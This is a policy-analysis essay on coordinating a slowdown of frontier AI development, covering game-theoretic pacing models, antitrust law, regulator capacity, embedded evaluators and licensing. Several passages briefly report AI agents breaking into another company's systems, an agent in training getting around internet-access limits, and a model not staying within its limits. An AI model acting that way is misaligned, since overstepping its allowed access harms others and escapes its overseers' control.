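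When one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to hold back while the other catches up. The leader will do this if its models are not too far beyond what safety knowledge can handle. Otherwise it prefers to keep racing and stay ahead.

Hidden capabilities undermine pacing because they give a firm that cheats time to get ahead. Suppose a model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when its developer deploys it, a fixed time *L* after building it. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the other can react, and keeps that lead even if the other then races too. Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is low, and survives any delay if the hazard is high enough. At hazards in between, pacing survives only up to a maximum delay. For the values used in the table and a constant hazard of 0.9, that maximum is about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of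 0.6 it is only 0.09, so firms that see less danger have to disclose much faster for pacing to hold. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an evaluator placed inside the company.

Neither model covers what happens to pacing when a third or fourth firm joins. A third firm would have to disclose as promptly as the other two, and a single secretive developer could make the others doubt the agreement.

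### What one developer achieves by slowing alone

A developer that can't get an agreement could still slow down and hope that others follow. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates the effect with the same illustrative numbers as before, in which three racing developers each devote 50 percent of their computing power to capability and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one developer cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the level that would be best for all three together, the other two respond by cutting theirs only to 35 percent.

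If only one of the three developers cuts its spending to 0.06 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. A common rule that held all three to that level would lower it to 6 percent, so the lone developer achieves about 27 percent of the rule's benefit. If it cuts its spending only to 10 percent, it achieves 30 percent of the benefit of a common rule at that level.

When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals' response depends partly on how many developers there are. Gan finds that the others also slow down only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of developers. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. That multiple is 0 with two developers, 3 with three, 8 with four and 15 with five. A lone rival therefore always slows down somewhat in response, while a larger group of rivals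 is more likely to speed up.

In this model, a voluntary pledge by all three developers to spend 0.06 percent would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed.

### What developers tried in 2026

Employees made the first large public appeal. In July, 1,386 people who worked at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow frontier development. This request fits the models, in which being able to see what rivals do is important.

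In August two companies paused some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended one type of training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Axios reported. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held its largest planned training run of that type until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations of its models and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

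Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. The news agency ANI summarised its three steps as evaluators inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could carry out alone. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Hassabis and Musk also expressed support. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns.

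Later that month OpenAI paused again. The Press Trust of India reported that the company had stopped most work in which its most capable models use software tools, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

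These companies paused because of problems with their own models, and none made its pause conditional on a rival's. The pauses in August lasted only weeks. These cases are evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a delay while its competitors carry on, at least when the danger is plain and the delay is short. They provide little evidence about whether several developers could keep a longer agreement.

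The closest thing to a joint agreement came on 29 September, when the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and places no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

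Gan therefore expects it not to slow the race. Audits might lead developers to do more safety work, so he calculates what would happen if all three used 25 percent of their computing power for safety instead of 5 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but the developers race harder, raising the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 percent. With 25 percent used for safety and a common speed limit, the chance would be about 4 percent. The model doesn't measure how well the audits themselves would work, and they could catch problems that its formulas leave out.

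By the end of November, Amodei was directing his proposals at Congress. The 60-to-90-day pause he suggested in his second essay would be required by law, so no developer would have to trust the others to observe it voluntarily.

### What competition law allows

The main American law on such agreements is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal in itself, whatever reasons the firms give. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

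Safety is a weak defence under either test. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden its engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court answered that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that the society could not defend its rule by claiming that competition was unsafe. A court might apply the same reasoning to a promise by rival developers to delay their models.

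Developers still have several lawful options:

- **Pausing alone.** Section 1 covers agreements, so a company may slow down whenever it likes if it decides to do so independently.
- **Asking for a law.** Rivals may lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition among them.
- **Setting standards and doing research together.** Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standards work. Firms that notify the authorities within 90 days of signing their agreement can also limit their liability to actual damages, instead of the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can usually claim.

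Agreeing on how to test models for dangerous abilities probably falls under the last of these. A joint decision not to train or release a model is much riskier, because it looks like a limit on output. The companies' regular meetings under the White House Accord fall between the two, and Gan notes that the law firm Crowell & Moring has said the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Four consumers have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI.

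Gan's model supports treating agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, because slower research would leave more computing power for serving existing AI models to customers. But his model doesn't include prices, so he doesn't claim that customers would be better off or that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

Having few developers makes an agreement to hold back easier to reach but harder to defend in court. Judges who apply the rule of reason consider how much of the market the firms control, and three leading developers control most of it. A merger, if the authorities allowed it, would avoid this problem because a company cannot illegally conspire with itself. The merged developer could then slow down as much as it liked.

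### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Other critics have also made Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The history of cartels gives this warning some support. New entrants are one of the main things that break cartels up, so firms that agree to slow down have a reason to want newcomers slowed down too. The firms in the agreement would also save money on research while still selling their existing models.

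One reply is that self-interested firms can have an honest reason to want a slowdown. The firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models care only about profit, but they hold back when the danger is high enough, because a disaster would end their profits. Another reply is that a leader can lose its advantage through pacing, since in the second model it has to wait while its rival catches up.

The replies are strongest when the agreement is voluntary and covers only the leaders. Other companies could then continue, and Meta, which was about four months behind in mid-2026, could catch up during a four-month pause. For the same reason, the agreement would not keep the world safe for long. A law that also bound Meta would solve that safety problem, but it would also preserve the leaders' advantage. A company might ask for such a law because it sincerely feared a catastrophe or only because it wanted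 to keep its market, so the request alone is poor evidence of its motive.

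## How many developers a regulator can watch

A law that slowed every developer would need inspectors to check that they obeyed it, and few people have the skills to do this. A regulator with 100 inspectors could assign 33 to each of three developers, but only 10 to each of ten. People who favour having few developers conclude that concentration improves oversight. They assume that the regulator can't simply hire more inspectors, that much of the work has to be repeated at each firm, and that closer attention catches dangers a lighter check would miss.

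### Costs per firm and costs per model

Regulators have to repeat some work at each firm, such as learning who can approve a training run, how the internal tools work and where the company keeps its records. Other work depends on the number of models, training runs or deployments. For example, a new model needs new tests no matter which firm built it.

Suppose a regulator needs 10 inspectors for each developer and another 3 for each major model. It then needs 66 inspectors for three developers with four models each. If the developers merge and still build 12 models, it needs 46. If the merged developer builds only four models, it needs 22. More than half of the total reduction comes from building fewer models, which a rule could require without a merger.

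A bigger firm would probably also need more than 10 inspectors. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs warns in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "employee-level access means employee-level volume", because evaluators have to read risk reviews, training records and incident reports. A merged developer would produce more of these documents.

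### Staff, budgets and powers in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful models before their release. It has more than 100 technical staff, and in October the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But AISI is part of a government department and has no legal power to demand access to a model. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street statement from early December, the prime minister asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with evaluation.

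The American equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also relies on companies' cooperation. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put it at $15 million before the name change. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence its findings, while others hope the move will bring it more money.

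The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require developers to reduce risks. The European Commission, acting through the office, can order a model off the market or fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission, the office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists.

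The table divides each body's resources by three, the number of frontier developers, and separately by nine, the number of companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026.

| Body | Resources | Share per developer, if three | Share per developer, if nine | Can demand access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 100 technical staff | 33 | 11 | No |
| US CAISSI | $10 million a year | $3.3 million | $1.1 million | No |
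| EU AI Office | 125 staff of all kinds | 42 | 14 | Yes |

The real figures are lower, because many of these people do research, write standards or work on matters other than frontier models.

The regulator's budget may matter more than the number of developers. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the American centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. That would give the centre about $11 million for each of nine developers. If six of the nine closed and the budget stayed at $10 million, it would have only $3.3 million for each of the remaining three. A government that wants better oversight can start by increasing the budget, although it would take time to build up a staff of experienced inspectors.

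### Inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each of the country's more than 50 nuclear power plants. It moves them to a new site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Two inspectors can cover a plant partly because visiting specialists help them, reactors change slowly, and the rules for running reactors are detailed. AI systems change quickly, and the rules for developing them are not detailed.

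Large banks get far more attention. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase. At 65 per developer, AISI's technical staff could cover one and a half developers. But JPMorgan had some 260,000 employees, many times more than a company like Anthropic.

The 65 examiners did not prevent JPMorgan from losing more than $6 billion that year on trades made in its London office. A Senate investigation found that the bank had kept the regulator poorly informed about the trades. A large inspection team can still miss a danger if it relies on the company to point it out.

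### Reviewing a safety case

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The developer has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. Safety cases suit a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules, but each one needs its own expert review.

METR (2026), the testing organisation, did such a review of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI research and development. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, among other things, and cited its own earlier research showing that answers to similar surveys are unreliable. An inspector with a checklist might only have confirmed that Anthropic had done a survey. But METR's review came out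 in May, about three months after the report, which is longer than a leading model usually stays in first place.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) when such tailored judgement is worth the work. Detailed rules take more work to write than a broad standard, but less work to apply to each case. Suppose rules take 1,000 days of work to write and 20 days to apply to each model, while a safety case takes 120 days to review. Safety cases then take less work overall if the regulator reviews fewer than 10 models before it has to rewrite the rules.

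Kaplow's condition is about the number of cases, so it supports having few developers only if they also build fewer models. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight of frontier developers, then moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves.

A regulator can sometimes handle many safety cases. Britain has required them from offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people, and the regulator has had to cover well over a hundred installations. But engineers understand how oil platforms fail much better than anyone understands advanced AI. In November AISI wrote to the prime minister that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s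 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure evaluators can learn much from test results about behaviour outside the test. Having only one developer to inspect would not solve either problem.

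### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 are an attempt at closer oversight without a regulator. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They have offices, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

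The evaluators at Anthropic cannot see customer data or legally privileged messages, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that their access to the models' architecture is also limited. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove details in a few agreed categories. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

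Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued against such ties in an open letter, saying embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

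OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

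Outside evaluators also need a developer's employees to be willing to talk to them. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Embedded evaluation is probably the form of oversight that benefits most from having few developers. Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a proposal to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR already keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other researchers. If each company needs its own team of six, three developers need 18 evaluators and nine need 54, and only a handful of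 small organisations can supply them. These evaluators also cannot order a company to do anything, unlike bank examiners, who work for an agency that can.

### Judging one developer by another

A regulator with only one developer has nothing to compare it with. The economist Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) shows how comparisons can help a regulator that knows less than the firms it oversees. For example, if a regulator lets several identical water companies, each with a monopoly in its own town, charge whatever their water costs to supply, no company gains by cutting costs. Shleifer proposed basing each company's price on the average cost of the others. A company then keeps whatever it saves and pays for its own waste. In his model, every company cuts its costs to the efficient level, and the regulator doesn't need to know that level in advance.

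The same idea could apply to AI safety. Suppose a developer says it needs 12 months to protect its model weights against a certain kind of thief. If two similar companies did this in five and seven months, the regulator can reasonably set a deadline of six. If there is only one developer, the regulator has to accept the 12 months or guess how long the work should take.

Each extra developer makes the comparison more accurate, but by less than the one before. If the time each developer needs varies randomly around a common average, with a standard deviation of σ, the average of *k* other developers is off by about σ/√*k*. That is σ with two developers, including the one being judged, 0.71σ with three and 0.33σ with ten. The biggest improvement comes from having a second developer. When large water companies in England and Wales want to merge, the competition authority considers, under British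 law, whether the merger would make it harder for the regulator to compare the remaining companies.

Shleifer warned that firms could defeat the method by colluding, for instance if all three developers claimed to need 12 months. The method also works only for things the regulator can measure, such as how long a company tests a model or how quickly it reports an accident, and the regulator can't measure the chance of a catastrophe. If every developer's safeguards are inadequate, the best of them will still look good by comparison. Keeping evaluators at different companies apart makes comparison harder, although a government regulator with access to every company could compare the companies without passing on their secrets.

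### Punishing a company the state needs

A regulator's threats work only if it is willing to carry them out. If it suspends one of three equally capable developers, customers can switch to the other two. Suspending the only developer would cut off everyone, including the government.

Accounting had this problem after 2002, when American prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen and the firm collapsed, leaving four large accounting firms. Three years later KPMG, one of the four, admitted helping clients evade taxes through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors accepted $456 million and an outside monitor instead of seeking a conviction. The attorney general said convicting an organisation could hurt innocent workers and even affect the national economy.

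Governments already rely on frontier developers. Britain's new biosecurity programme will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). In the United States, the standards agency NIST lists guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation among the tasks of its AI centre, CAISI. That role may make the centre reluctant to embarrass American developers. Still, the US government will sometimes act against a leading developer, as it did when it briefly suspended Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

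A regulator can also penalize a developer without interrupting a service people depend on, by fining it or by blocking its next model while the current one stays available. Such a threat could work even against a lone developer, unless the government badly wants the next model for itself, perhaps to stay ahead of China.

### Developers outside the leading group

If inspectors concentrate on a few large firms, smaller developers might escape notice even where the law covers them. A regulator that assigned 30 of its 100 inspectors to each of three leaders would have 10 left for everyone else. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI will not see what happens at Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISSI has assessed that model, which it could download without Z.ai's permission. But an outside tester that has to wait for an open-weight model's release can find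 a danger only after it is too late to recall the model.

Watching the leaders gives a regulator some warning about the followers, since open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 trail the leaders by months. If inspectors find that a leader's new model could help someone make a biological weapon, a government may have several months to prepare before anyone can download an equally capable one. The government has less time if a follower catches up faster in that skill or if someone steals the leader's weights.

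Inspectors at the leading companies would learn much less about people who modify open-weight models, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than training the model. Governments can look for those people by investigating incidents. Britain's 2026 budget includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Such a unit can trace an incident to a developer that no regulator was watching, but only after the agent has done something wrong.

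## Licences, compute thresholds and regulatory capture

A safety rule can reduce the number of developers. The most direct way is to require a licence, which a firm must get before it may act and which a government can refuse or withdraw. According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, approved no new major carrier in 40 years. Other rules let anyone enter the market but make entry expensive. Lawmakers can limit that expense with a compute threshold or a revenue threshold. A compute threshold applies legal duties only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, while a revenue threshold applies them only to companies with sales above a set amount.

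### What a fixed cost does to small and large firms

If audits, paperwork and legal advice cost every developer $20 million a year, a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend 20 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend only 0.1 percent. A revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt the start-up, but once it reached that threshold it would have to pay the full $20 million, or 4 percent of its revenue.

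Even an unequal burden may not drive anyone out. In the Cournot model that economists use to study cartels, *n* identical firms each earn 4*M*/(*n* + 1)² before fixed costs, where *M* is what a monopolist would earn. Suppose *M* is $30 billion a year and each developer has fixed costs of $4 billion, mostly for training. Four firms would each earn $4.8 billion and make a profit. A fifth would reduce each firm's earnings to $3.3 billion, so it stays out. Adding $20 million for compliance doesn't change this. The rule would have to cost each firm more than $800 million a year before one of the four left.

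If the rule cost $900 million, the three remaining firms would each earn $7.5 billion and keep $2.6 billion of it after all their costs, up from $0.8 billion before the rule. So large firms can profit from a rule if it is expensive enough to remove a rival, but otherwise it only costs them money.

Waiting for approval can cost a developer more than the paperwork. A newcomer that spends $100 million a month on staff and chips would lose $900 million if approval took nine months. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter from amuse on X, warns that a shortage of qualified assessors could keep new companies out as effectively as a ban.

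### Who the laws cover

Compute thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of learned values in the model times the number of words or word fragments it trains on. A model with 500 billion learned values that trains on 15 trillion fragments needs about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold for its strictest duties but below the 10²⁶ threshold in three American states.

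| Law | Who has the fullest duties | Main duties | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the European Commission designates | Test models and reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
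| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, but report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Same as New York |

The EU's threshold does not depend on revenue, so a start-up that trains a large enough model faces the same basic duties as Google. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold if that model is as capable as the most advanced ones. The state laws set lighter duties for frontier developers with less revenue, who must publish a shorter report on each new model and report serious incidents.

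Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says a federal draft with the same $500 million threshold would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind. The state laws count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by being a small part of a big group. Meta easily meets the revenue test and would be covered as soon as it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Moving to another state would also do little to avoid these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because developers offer their models throughout the country.

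From January 2027, New York and Illinois will bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a share of the regulator's costs. This is closer to registration than to a licence, since the developer mainly has to identify itself, its owners and its contacts. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, operating without a statement in Illinois can cost $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees, which is a small penalty for a company with $500 million in revenue.

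### What compliance costs

Official estimates give little information about what these laws cost frontier developers. *SB 53* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the state's bill, estimates only public spending, including about $2 million a year for eight staff at the state's justice department. Supporters quoted in the analysis called the duties minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily.

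Most European estimates concern a different part of the AI Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €400,000 or more. A firm with a turnover of €10 million and a 10 percent profit margin would lose 40 percent of a year's profit. But ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff said it would be misleading to count these systems as a cost of the law, because most companies making AI already had them. Intellera (2022), a consulting firm, estimated the cost for one small provider at 1.0 to 17.3 percent of revenue, depending on the scenario. These estimates vary too much to show whether a rule would drive small firms out, and a frontier developer that spends billions on training is in a very different position.

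Sparing newcomers also creates safety risks. A start-up with no sales but billions from investors could train a frontier model without facing the fullest duties under the state laws. And as training methods improve, developers will be able to build dangerous models with less computing power. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. EU law requires the European Commission to adjust the EU's compute threshold when technology changes.

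### From licences for developers to licences for auditors

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. He also said the rules shouldn't slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed their own licensing body. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

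Congress has not passed a licensing law. The main federal proposal in late 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would license outside auditors instead of developers. A discussion draft in June would have required every developer with revenue above $500 million to hire a licensed auditor every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill introduced in July would require annual audits of large developers. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuing assessment by licensed organisations. The Government Accountability Office would check each year whether enough of these organisations existed.

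The commerce secretary would still be able to suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains. This power differs from a licensing requirement because a developer could proceed until the government intervened.

In October, Representative Pramila Jayapal went further by releasing a framework for a National AI Charter Act, modelled on the licensing of national banks. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, and both would have to renew that permission every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the framework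 is not yet a bill and doesn't define an "AI company". It has no threshold below which companies are exempt, so it could discourage newcomers more than the state laws do.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which may improve the chances of stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

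### What happened with medicines and privacy

In 1962, the US Congress tightened drug law by requiring companies to prove that new medicines were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), used market data from before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed nearly all of the fall to the law. He probably overestimated its effect, because Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that drug research also became less productive in Britain, which had different rules, although the fall there was smaller.

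Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that drug regulation severely reduced the research productivity of small American firms. Large firms' research suffered much less, and they gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost. Critics of AI licences fear that licensing would have the same effect.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. One week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. By the end of the year, both effects had disappeared for suppliers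 overall, but they lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect on small products. It followed about 4 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half. Because the law took effect everywhere in the EU on the same day, other causes are harder to rule out than if only some countries had adopted it.

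These studies show that a rule can concentrate a market without anyone intending it to. They are a better guide to licensing every AI company than to the American state laws, because the GDPR and the drug laws covered much smaller firms than the state laws do. Both fields also began with more than three leading firms. The studies measure effects on markets, but a rule that concentrates a market may still be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm.

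### What counts as capture

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known account of how firms influence the rules that govern them, argues that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will use that power to keep new firms out. The theory explains why a company might welcome regulation, but a company's support for a rule doesn't prove capture.

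Some authors define regulatory capture very broadly. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) treats letting large AI firms significantly influence policy as a form of capture. By that standard, almost any law written with expert advice from industry is suspect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption. Officials can come to share an industry's views because they depend on it for information.

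Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, show that the policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and caused the change. Carpenter also distinguishes capture that keeps rivals out from "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken the rules that apply to themselves. Strict rules that only large firms can afford reduce the number of developers, while weak rules don't change it but may make every developer less safe.

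### What AI companies lobbied for

California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, would have required audits and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes, and lawmakers adopted several, including one that limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it.

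SB 53, which replaced SB 1047, dropped the earlier bill's ban and audits and mainly required transparency. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. The Senate's analysis lists several technology trade groups among the bill's opponents, including one whose members include Google and Meta. Most of the established companies did not support these bills, which suggests they did not see them as a way to keep start-ups out.

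New York also weakened its law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, lawmakers replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test. They cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These changes served the industry's interest in lighter duties, but the texts alone don't prove that companies caused them.

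Companies have been more supportive since then. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, which was the first to require outside audits. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI published an essay calling for mandatory national safety rules. Timothy Carney argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that the industry did not need to capture the regulations because it had created them.

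Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it covers a developer only if it builds very large models and has either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The bill would require outside evaluation but override some state laws. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

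This draft offers little support for the claim that Anthropic wants to exclude small companies. Its spending test would cover a rich newcomer that the state laws' revenue test misses, but a compliance cost of $20 million would be at most 2 percent of what that newcomer spends on research. The draft's limits on government power are better evidence of corrosive capture, because they would protect Anthropic from regulators as well as from conflicting state laws. They could also reflect a sincere fear of arbitrary orders, since the government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models in June.

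Townhall makes a different case against Anthropic, arguing that the company's investors have funded much of the AI safety movement and that the evaluators and official advisers would come from the same circle. It also objects that Amodei's September essay favours audits, which cost a start-up proportionally more, and doesn't mention product liability, under which companies would pay more if they did more harm. The funding ties raise a question about the evaluators' independence. But Townhall thinks the competitor with the most to lose is Meta, which made more than $60 billion in profit last year. Audit fees would not drive Meta out of the market, though a ban on releasing model weights could hurt its open models.

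### What research on AI lobbying found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried mainly that companies would use their influence to prevent regulation, weaken it or make it favour some goals over others. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues lawmakers discuss, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 influence over academic research. The interviews show what informed people feared before most of these laws passed, but they don't measure how much companies changed any law.

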